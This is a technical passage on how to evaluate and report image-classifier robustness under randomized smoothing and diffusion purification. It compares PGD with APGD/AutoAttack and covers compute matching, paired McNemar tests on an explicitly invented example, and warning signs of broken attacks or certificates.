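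The smoothing result is a little surprising, because fixing the noise should make the model easier to attack. An attacker who knows the noise has to fool only those noisy copies, and with just five of them, an attack should be able to exploit their peculiarities. Fixing the noise also removes the certificate, because the copies are no longer a valid random sample. Lucas and colleagues also expected the fixed version to be easier to attack in principle, and they suggest further study of what an attacker gains from knowing the seed. The attack may have been too weak to benefit, since it maximizes the averaged loss and not the loss of the averaged prediction. A comparison with SmoothAdv could test this.

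DiffPure gave a different pattern. Under APGD, the original random version kept 88% accuracy, compared with 67% with a single fixed seed and 83% when the defence alternated between two seeds. With three seeds, it matched the random version. Lucas and colleagues note that the single-seed version has 76% of the original's robustness, and attribute most of the defence's robustness to its deterministic denoising.

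The 21-point gap between 67% and 88% could mean that random noise protects DiffPure, or that the noise prevents APGD from finding errors that exist.

The second reading is more likely if the attack did not average its gradients over the noise, and the results with two and three seeds suggest it did not. An attacker who averages over three known noise patterns faces no randomness, yet three patterns were enough to restore the full 88%. Alternating seeds would also disturb APGD's step-size rule, because consecutive losses would be computed with different noise.

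Lucas and colleagues also describe an attack called the Nag Factor, which needs no optimization. The attacker submits the same input repeatedly until the classifier gets it wrong. If a randomized classifier is correct with probability p on each attempt, it is correct on all N attempts with probability p^N. Repetition doesn't help against a deterministic classifier, which gives the same answer every time.

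To measure how repeated attempts affect smoothing, researchers in one study classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test image and divided the results into groups of n votes. Accuracy fell with repeated attempts even at n = 100. For example, if the correct class has a 61% share and there is one rival, the rival wins a majority of 100 votes only about 1% of the time, but it wins at least once in 100 attempts about 60% of the time. An evaluation that scores one attack more times than the other can therefore produce a difference unrelated to how well the attacks search.

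A deterministic version of smoothing also makes it easier to check for gradient masking. Lucas and colleagues test a grid of points in a small slice, with one to six dimensions, around an image, then run PGD in the same slice. On an undefended network, one run of PGD found 92% of the vulnerable images that any method found, and the grid found 98%. On a defence known to mask gradients, PGD found 63% and the grid 95%. They did not apply this check to smoothing, though their fixed-noise version would allow it.

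### PGD against AutoAttack on DiffPure

Direct comparisons do exist for defences that clean images with generative models. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, tested DiffPure and an earlier defence of this kind, ADP, on CIFAR-10. Their PGD attack ran for 200 iterations and averaged 20 noise samples per gradient. These are the robust accuracies in percent:

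| Defence | Budget | PGD with noise averaging | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ADP | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 33.48 | 59.53 |
| DiffPure | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 46.84 | 63.60 |
| ADP | ℓ2, 0.5 | 73.32 | 79.57 |
| DiffPure | ℓ2, 0.5 | 79.45 | 81.70 |

PGD was the stronger attack in all four cases. Lee and Kim recommend it over AutoAttack for this type of defence. The gap between the two attacks was 17 to 26 points for ℓ∞ but 2 to 6 points for ℓ2, the distance that smoothing certifies. For DiffPure under ℓ2, the 2-point gap is not much larger than the variation between runs.

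The way an evaluator computes gradients mattered even more than the choice of attack. DiffPure cleans an image in many small steps, and backpropagating through all of them takes a lot of memory. The original DiffPure evaluation used the adjoint method, which saves memory but depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver. Lee and Kim instead backpropagated through a shorter version of the cleaning process. Under PGD, DiffPure's ℓ∞ accuracy was 74.38% with the adjoint method and 46.84% with the shorter process.

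Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, computed the full gradient by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them. With 200 steps and 20 noise samples, PGD reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 45.83%. Doubling the samples gave 45.64% and doubling the steps gave 46.16%, both well within the variation between runs, so this attack seems to have converged. These results make the 88% that Lucas and colleagues measured under APGD look far too high, unless their budget was much smaller.

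In an appendix, Li, Sun and colleagues report that PGD was stronger than AutoAttack even when both attacks averaged the same number of noise samples. They suggest that randomness may interfere with AutoAttack's automatic step size. This fits the argument that a noisy loss makes APGD shorten its steps too early, but they did not isolate that mechanism. AutoAttack also checks each adversarial example only once, which may explain some of the gap. In addition, PGD used 200 iterations, twice AutoAttack's default.

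Later papers have adopted PGD with noise averaging, though not always consistently. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses PGD with 200 steps and 20 noise samples, citing several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of diffusion defences. But it uses AutoAttack to compare its defence with adversarial training, and this could favour the diffusion defence. In *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024), diffusion defences did better under AutoAttack and adversarially trained networks did better under PGD with noise averaging, so the choice of attack could change which type of defence appears more robust.

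Like smoothing, DiffPure adds Gaussian noise to the image, and some smoothing methods also put a diffusion denoiser in front of the classifier. But DiffPure classifies each image from a single noisy run, while a smoothed classifier takes a vote over many noisy copies. Gradients are also harder to compute through DiffPure's long cleaning process than through a network that sees the noisy image directly or after one denoising step. The large ℓ∞ gaps are therefore a reason to test APGD carefully on smoothing, but they do not indicate how much accuracy would change.

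### AutoAttack on other randomized defences

The original AutoAttack paper includes results on randomized defences, none of which is certified smoothing. Croce and Hein tested an ensemble of networks with internal noise (Wang et al.), a defence that randomly removes pixels and reconstructs the image (Yang et al.), and the energy-based model JEM. These are the robust accuracies in percent on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

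| Defence | Originally reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang et al. | 51.48 | 48.81 | 49.37 | 45.56 |
| Yang et al., adversarially trained | 52.8 | 30.1 | 31.9 | 26.3 |
| Yang et al., standard | 40.8 | 21.5 | 24.3 | 18.2 |
| JEM-10 | 47.6 | 11.69 | 15.88 | 9.92 |
| JEM-1 | 41.8 | 9.15 | 13.85 | 8.15 |
| JEM-0 | 19.8 | 7.19 | 12.63 | 6.36 |

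AutoAttack lowered reported accuracy by 6 to 38 percentage points. This shows that the original evaluations were weak, but not that APGD is better than PGD, because Croce and Hein did not run PGD with the same noise averaging and number of iterations. For JEM, the drop did not depend on noise averaging, since Croce and Hein attacked JEM-0, in which randomness has little influence, without averaging and with five restarts, and reused the same adversarial examples on JEM-1 and JEM-10.

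Cross-entropy was stronger than DLR on all of these defences, by 0.6 to 5.4 points, whereas DLR had been stronger on average on deterministic ℓ∞ networks. This suggests that an evaluator should try both losses on a smoothed classifier and not assume that DLR is better because it is newer.

Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was much weaker than APGD. The ensemble of Wang et al. kept 78.61% accuracy under Square Attack and 48.81% under APGD on cross-entropy. Lucas and colleagues note that randomness makes black-box attacks less effective, so Square Attack's weak result does not rule out gradient masking. The black-box tests of smoothing by Maho and colleagues also have little bearing on the choice between PGD and APGD.

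Attacks on randomized defences do not always need to average over noise. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) found that most defences that randomly transform their input have too little randomness to withstand even ordinary PGD. They also found that such defences become less effective as the network learns to ignore the transformation. Smoothing trains its base classifier to ignore Gaussian noise, so ordinary PGD on the base classifier may be a reasonable attack at low σ. This would fit Salman and colleagues' finding that ordinary PGD beat SmoothAdv when SmoothAdv used a single noise draw, though SmoothAdv became stronger when it averaged over more draws.

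Some papers use "APGD" for attacks other than AutoAttack's Auto-PGD. In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), which studies ensembles that pick one of several networks at random for each input, it means adaptive PGD, an attack that averages over the networks and, unlike Auto-PGD, does not set its own step size. In *Torchattacks* (2020), the paper that introduced the library, it means averaged PGD. Both attacks are PGD with averaging, so results for them are not evidence about AutoAttack's APGD.

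The ensemble results are still useful for judging what averaging can achieve. An ensemble has only a few networks, so the attacker can compute the average exactly, without sampling noise. Even so, ARC-R, an attack designed for such ensembles, found errors that adaptive PGD missed, and more noise draws could not have closed that gap.

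## Running and reporting a comparison of the two attacks

A fair comparison of PGD with APGD changes only the optimizer. This takes care, because the two attacks usually come from different code, with different losses, step counts and numbers of noise draws. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) names three recurring faults in attack comparisons: mismatched target models, implementations that nobody has checked against the original code, and unequal computing budgets. With a smoothed classifier, the noise in the attack and in the scoring can also create or hide a difference between the attacks.

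### The procedure

1. Fix the base network, σ, the radii, the list of test images, the number of votes in PREDICT and α before running any attack.
2. Run PREDICT and CERTIFY on the unaltered images.
3. Give both attacks the same objective, noise draws, starting point and number of steps.
4. Tune PGD's step size on images outside the test list.
5. Keep the best image each attack finds, judged on noise that the attack did not use.
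6. Score that image once with PREDICT, using fresh noise and many votes (10,000, say).
7. Record for each image and attack whether PREDICT was correct, wrong or abstained.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) allows a defence to keep fresh noise draws secret, but not a single fixed noise vector, because an attacker could work it out. An evaluator who fixes the seed to make smoothing deterministic should therefore give the attacker the seed.

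Certifying first shows which images the attacks can matter for. Of the 500 ImageNet images that Cohen and colleagues certified, only about 90 were undecided at radius 0.5. Attacking only those 90, plus a sample of the certified images to check for bugs, saves most of the attack computation. Certification takes 100,100 forward passes per image at the usual settings, or about 15 hours for 500 images at the speed Cohen and colleagues reported. An attack with 100 steps and 128 draws takes 12,800 forward and 12,800 backward passes per image. That is less than half the work of certification, even if a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, so there is little reason to use fewer steps or draws.

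The choice of objective comes before the choice of optimizer. Tramèr and colleagues usually first constructed a loss on which gradient descent could succeed, then chose a method to optimize it, and repeated both steps as they learned more. For smoothing, the natural starting point is the SmoothAdv objective. If PGD maximizes that objective while APGD maximizes the averaged loss, the result is weak evidence about either optimizer. Using the same fixed noise vectors for both attacks also prevents the step-size errors that fresh noise can cause in APGD.

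PGD needs a well-chosen step size, or the comparison will favor APGD. When Lee and Kim varied only the step size of their attack on DiffPure, robust accuracy was 46.84% with a step of 0.005, 50.12% with 0.010 and 62.93% with 0.025. That 16-point range is far larger than any difference between PGD and APGD in the deterministic ℓ2 tests. The evaluator could try steps of r/10, r/4, r/2 and 2r on a hundred spare images and use the strongest for the whole test. Trying all four on every test image and keeping the most damaging result would amount to four restarts, so APGD should then get four as well.

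APGD has no step size to tune, but its results depend on the implementation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) tested 102 attack implementations on deterministic networks and scored each by how close it came to the smallest successful changes found by any of the attacks. On ImageNet with ℓ2 distance, APGD scored 95.9% in one library, which used the DLR loss by default, and 36.2% in its original code, which used cross-entropy. In another case, using five random starts instead of one used up the allowed passes through the network, and the score fell from 90.9% to about 26%. A paper that reports only that it used APGD therefore omits details that can greatly change the result, such as the implementation, the loss and the number of random starts.

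For each attack, *AttackBench* keeps the best image rather than the last one, and the same rule makes sense here. Choosing that image with fresh noise avoids overrating an attack because of a lucky draw. *DiffAttack* (2023) similarly notes that a single misclassification by a diffusion defence does not show that the defence usually misclassifies the image.

### Matching the computation

The cost of an attack on one image is roughly

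steps × noise draws per step × restarts,

counted in gradient evaluations of the base network. Single runs at published settings differ by a factor of ten:

| Attack | Steps | Noise draws | Gradient evaluations per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD, Cohen and colleagues | 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| SmoothAdv with PGD, Salman and colleagues | 20 | 128 | 2,560 |
| APGD in AutoAttack's "rand" version, one loss | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |

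An evaluator who used the first and last rows unchanged would give PGD ten times as much computation as APGD. If PGD then broke more images, the extra noise draws alone might explain the difference.

Results on diffusion defences suggest how large this effect can be. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* reports accuracy under 20 steps of PGD with one noise sample and with ten. Going from one sample to ten lowered DiffPure's accuracy from 69.04% to 55.96%, and that of three similar defences by 12 to 13 points. If a PGD run with one sample were compared with an APGD run with ten, a gap of this size would therefore not by itself show that APGD is the stronger attack.

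The comparison by Dhar and colleagues may have a similar problem. Their "APGD" used at least 200 iterations per image across both losses and all restarts. If their 20-step PGD ran only once, APGD had at least ten times as many iterations.

Both attacks should use the same number of steps and the same number of draws per step, not just the same total number of gradient evaluations. Twenty steps with 128 draws each and 128 steps with 20 draws each both use 2,560 gradient evaluations. If, as before, the variance of a single-draw gradient is 100 times the squared length of the true gradient, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about 0.75 with 128 draws and 0.41 with 20. The second attack takes more steps but in less accurate directions, so it is hard to say in advance which would be stronger.

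It also helps to run both attacks at two budgets, such as 100 steps with 128 draws and 100 steps with 256. If doubling the draws changes PGD's result by more than the gap between PGD and APGD, neither attack has converged enough for the comparison to show which is better.

Some recent guidance measures an attack's compute in queries, counting each forward pass and each backward pass as one. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, put the standard version of AutoAttack at up to 7,566 queries per image, and *AttackBench* allows each attack 2,000. Those figures are for ordinary networks. With 128 noise draws, one step on a smoothed classifier uses 256 queries, so a limit of 2,000 would allow only seven steps.

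### A paired test on invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose PREDICT classifies 500 test images correctly before any attack. At radius 0.5, PGD breaks 60 of them and APGD breaks 66, where "breaks" means that PREDICT then answers wrongly or abstains. They have 56 broken images in common:

| | APGD breaks the image | APGD fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PGD breaks the image | 56 | 4 |
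| PGD fails | 10 | 430 |

The attacks leave 88.0% and 86.8% of the 500 images correct, a gap of 1.2 points. To judge whether that gap could be chance, one should use the fact that both attacks faced the same images. The 486 images on which they agree say nothing about which is stronger. If the attacks were equally strong, each of the 14 disagreements would be like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test asks how often 14 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 10 to 4, in either direction:

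p = 2 × (1 + 14 + 91 + 364 + 1,001) / 2¹⁴ ≈ 0.18.

A gap this large would arise by chance almost one time in five, so the result is inconclusive and does not show that the attacks are equally strong. An approximate 95% interval for APGD's advantage runs from −0.3 to 2.7 points, which includes both zero and differences large enough to matter in a paper.

A test that treats the two results as coming from separate sets of images would give a p-value of about 0.57, because it ignores the large overlap. More images would make a difference between the attacks easier to detect. With 1,000 initially correct images and the same proportions, the disagreements would split 20 to 8, and p would be about 0.04.

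The McNemar test does not separate a difference between the algorithms from chance variation between runs. Running PGD a second time with new noise draws provides a control. If the two PGD runs also disagree on about 14 images, that much disagreement is normal for this classifier. If they disagree on only two or three, the change of optimizer probably explains most of the 14 disagreements between PGD and APGD.

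The number of images that at least one attack breaks is more informative about the defence than the count for either attack alone. Here that number is 56 + 4 + 10 = 70, which leaves 430 of the 500 images correct, or 86.0%. This accuracy is lower than under either attack alone. Scionis and colleagues similarly base their evaluation on the best result for each image over a pool of attacks, which they call the attack frontier. An evaluator who cares mainly about the defence should report the combined figure even if the comparison between PGD and APGD is inconclusive.

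Combining attacks on a randomized classifier creates more chances for an unlucky vote. If PREDICT abstains 30% of the time on each attack's version of a borderline image, it has a 51% chance of abstaining on at least one of the two. Averaging over several runs before choosing between attacks, as Croce and Hein do for randomized defences, reduces this risk. With smoothing, the evaluator can compare the two images' vote shares on one set of noise draws, then score only the more damaging image on a new set.

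### Warning signs

A wrong answer inside a certified radius is the first result to investigate, because it should almost never happen. A common cause is the order of preprocessing. Networks usually standardize their input by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, which is about 0.2 for CIFAR-10 pixels. Cohen and colleagues add the noise before this step so that the radius is in ordinary pixel units. If someone adds noise with σ = 0.5 after standardizing, the noise is only about 0.1 in pixel units, and so is a certified radius of 0.5. An attack with a budget of 0.5 in pixel units can then easily break the supposed certificate.

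CERTIFY and PREDICT may also be using different values of σ. If σ and the units are right, the evaluator can rescore the attacked image with 100,000 votes and certify the original again with fresh noise. A much smaller radius the second time suggests a rare sampling error in the first certificate. If the wrong class still wins and the new radius still covers the attacked image, the code almost certainly has a bug.

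Accuracy that stays high at very large radii points to a broken attack. Turning every pixel mid-grey moves a CIFAR-10 image by at most 0.5 × √3072, or about 27.7. g then receives the same input for every image, so its accuracy on ten equally common classes cannot exceed 10% at that radius. A working attack should reduce accuracy to 10% at a much smaller radius. If it doesn't, the evaluator can check how far the attacked images have moved. The steps may be too short to use the whole budget, and a budget measured after standardizing is only a fifth as large in the original pixel units.

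Saving attacked images as ordinary 8-bit files can also weaken an attack. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly over an ImageNet image changes each pixel value by about a third of a brightness level, which 8-bit rounding removes. Attacked images should therefore stay in floating point until PREDICT has scored them.

Accuracy should never rise as the radius grows. If it does, the search at the larger radius is missing errors found at the smaller one. Adding the image found at the smaller radius to the candidates at the larger one removes the rise, but the search at the larger radius probably still needs more steps or a different step size.

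If a gradient-free attack such as Square Attack beats both PGD and APGD, that suggests gradient masking. On one deterministic defence tested by Croce and Hein, accuracy was 39.99% under APGD with cross-entropy, 32.34% under APGD with the targeted DLR loss, and 20.44% under Square Attack. Square Attack is normally weaker than targeted APGD, and on networks trained for ℓ2 robustness it typically left accuracy at least 10 points higher. If it beats the gradient attacks on a smoothed classifier, the next things to try are averaging scores instead of probabilities, dividing the scores by a constant, and starting the gradient attacks from the images that Square Attack found.

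If the results keep changing as the number of noise draws increases, the attack has not converged. The evaluator should double the draws until the change is small compared with the gap being measured, and should run this check at the largest radius in the study, where the attack may need the most draws.

### A model results table

The table below continues the invented example. Suppose the 500 initially correct images came from a test set of 750, and the evaluator repeated the attacks at two other radii. Accuracies and abstentions are percentages of all 750 images, and the last two columns compare the attacks on the 500:

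| Radius r | Clean | Certified | Correct under PGD (abstained) | Correct under APGD (abstained) | Correct under both | Broken only by PGD / only by APGD | Exact p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 66.7 | 58.0 | 63.3 (0.5) | 63.1 (0.4) | 62.8 | 2 / 4 | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 66.7 | 49.1 | 58.7 (1.1) | 57.9 (0.9) | 57.3 | 4 / 10 | 0.18 |
| 0.75 | 66.7 | 38.0 | 52.3 (1.6) | 50.9 (1.7) | 50.0 | 7 / 17 | 0.06 |

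Dividing by 750 instead of 500 shrinks the gap at radius 0.5 from 1.2 points to 0.8, even though the images are the same. A paper should state its denominator. Using all test images makes the attack results comparable with certified accuracy.

The clean column supports a claim about accuracy without an attacker, and the certified column supports one about every ℓ2 attack up to radius r, including attacks not yet invented. The certified claim applies only to the smoothed classifier g and has a small chance of being wrong because of sampling error.

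The PGD and APGD columns each show only how many images survived that attack at these settings, so neither justifies saying that the classifier "is 58% robust". The column for both attacks gives the best available upper estimate of the share of these images on which g is robust at radius 0.5, about 57%. The certified column gives the lower estimate, about 49%.

That upper figure needs a small correction because an abstention does not show that g is wrong. If 8 of the 70 broken images only made PREDICT abstain, the upper limit for g rises from 57.3% to 58.4%, and any images on which PREDICT abstained before the attack could raise it a little further. Salman and colleagues count only correct answers towards empirical accuracy, so abstentions count as failures in their figures. Reporting abstentions separately lets readers use whichever definition they need.

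The last two columns compare the attacks and do not measure how good the defence is. APGD does better at all three radii in this example, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because every row uses the same 500 images. An image that only APGD breaks at 0.25 may well be one that only APGD breaks at 0.50. The three p-values are therefore not independent and cannot be combined as if they came from three experiments. It would be better to choose one radius for the test in advance and treat the results at the others as descriptive.

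Accuracy is still worth reporting at several radii. Scionis and colleagues found that rankings of defences depend heavily on the radius. On CIFAR-10, changing the ℓ2 radius moved 17 defences by at least five places. They recommend attacks that search for the smallest successful change, because one run then gives accuracy at every radius. Such attacks, including FAB, need adjusting for smoothing because they stop close to the decision boundary, where PREDICT tends to abstain. Running PGD and APGD separately at each radius avoids this problem but takes more computation.

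Other papers use parts of this layout. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports standard, certified and AutoAttack accuracy side by side and notes that AutoAttack accuracy can't be below certified accuracy. This holds for the deterministic networks in its experiments, but abstentions can break the rule for a smoothed classifier. *DRIFT* lists its own accuracy under ℓ2 PGD next to the certified accuracy of two smoothing defences at the same radii, and warns readers not to treat the two measures as equivalent. PGD accuracy is an upper limit on *DRIFT*'s robust accuracy, while certified accuracy is a lower limit for the smoothing defences, so *DRIFT* could have the higher number and still be less robust.

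The caption or appendix should give the remaining settings: σ, the number of votes and α, the objective, the number of steps, draws and restarts, PGD's step size and how the evaluator chose it, the source of the APGD code, and whether the attacks reused their noise. Publishing the outcome for each image would let others repeat the paired test or add a third attack without rerunning the first two.
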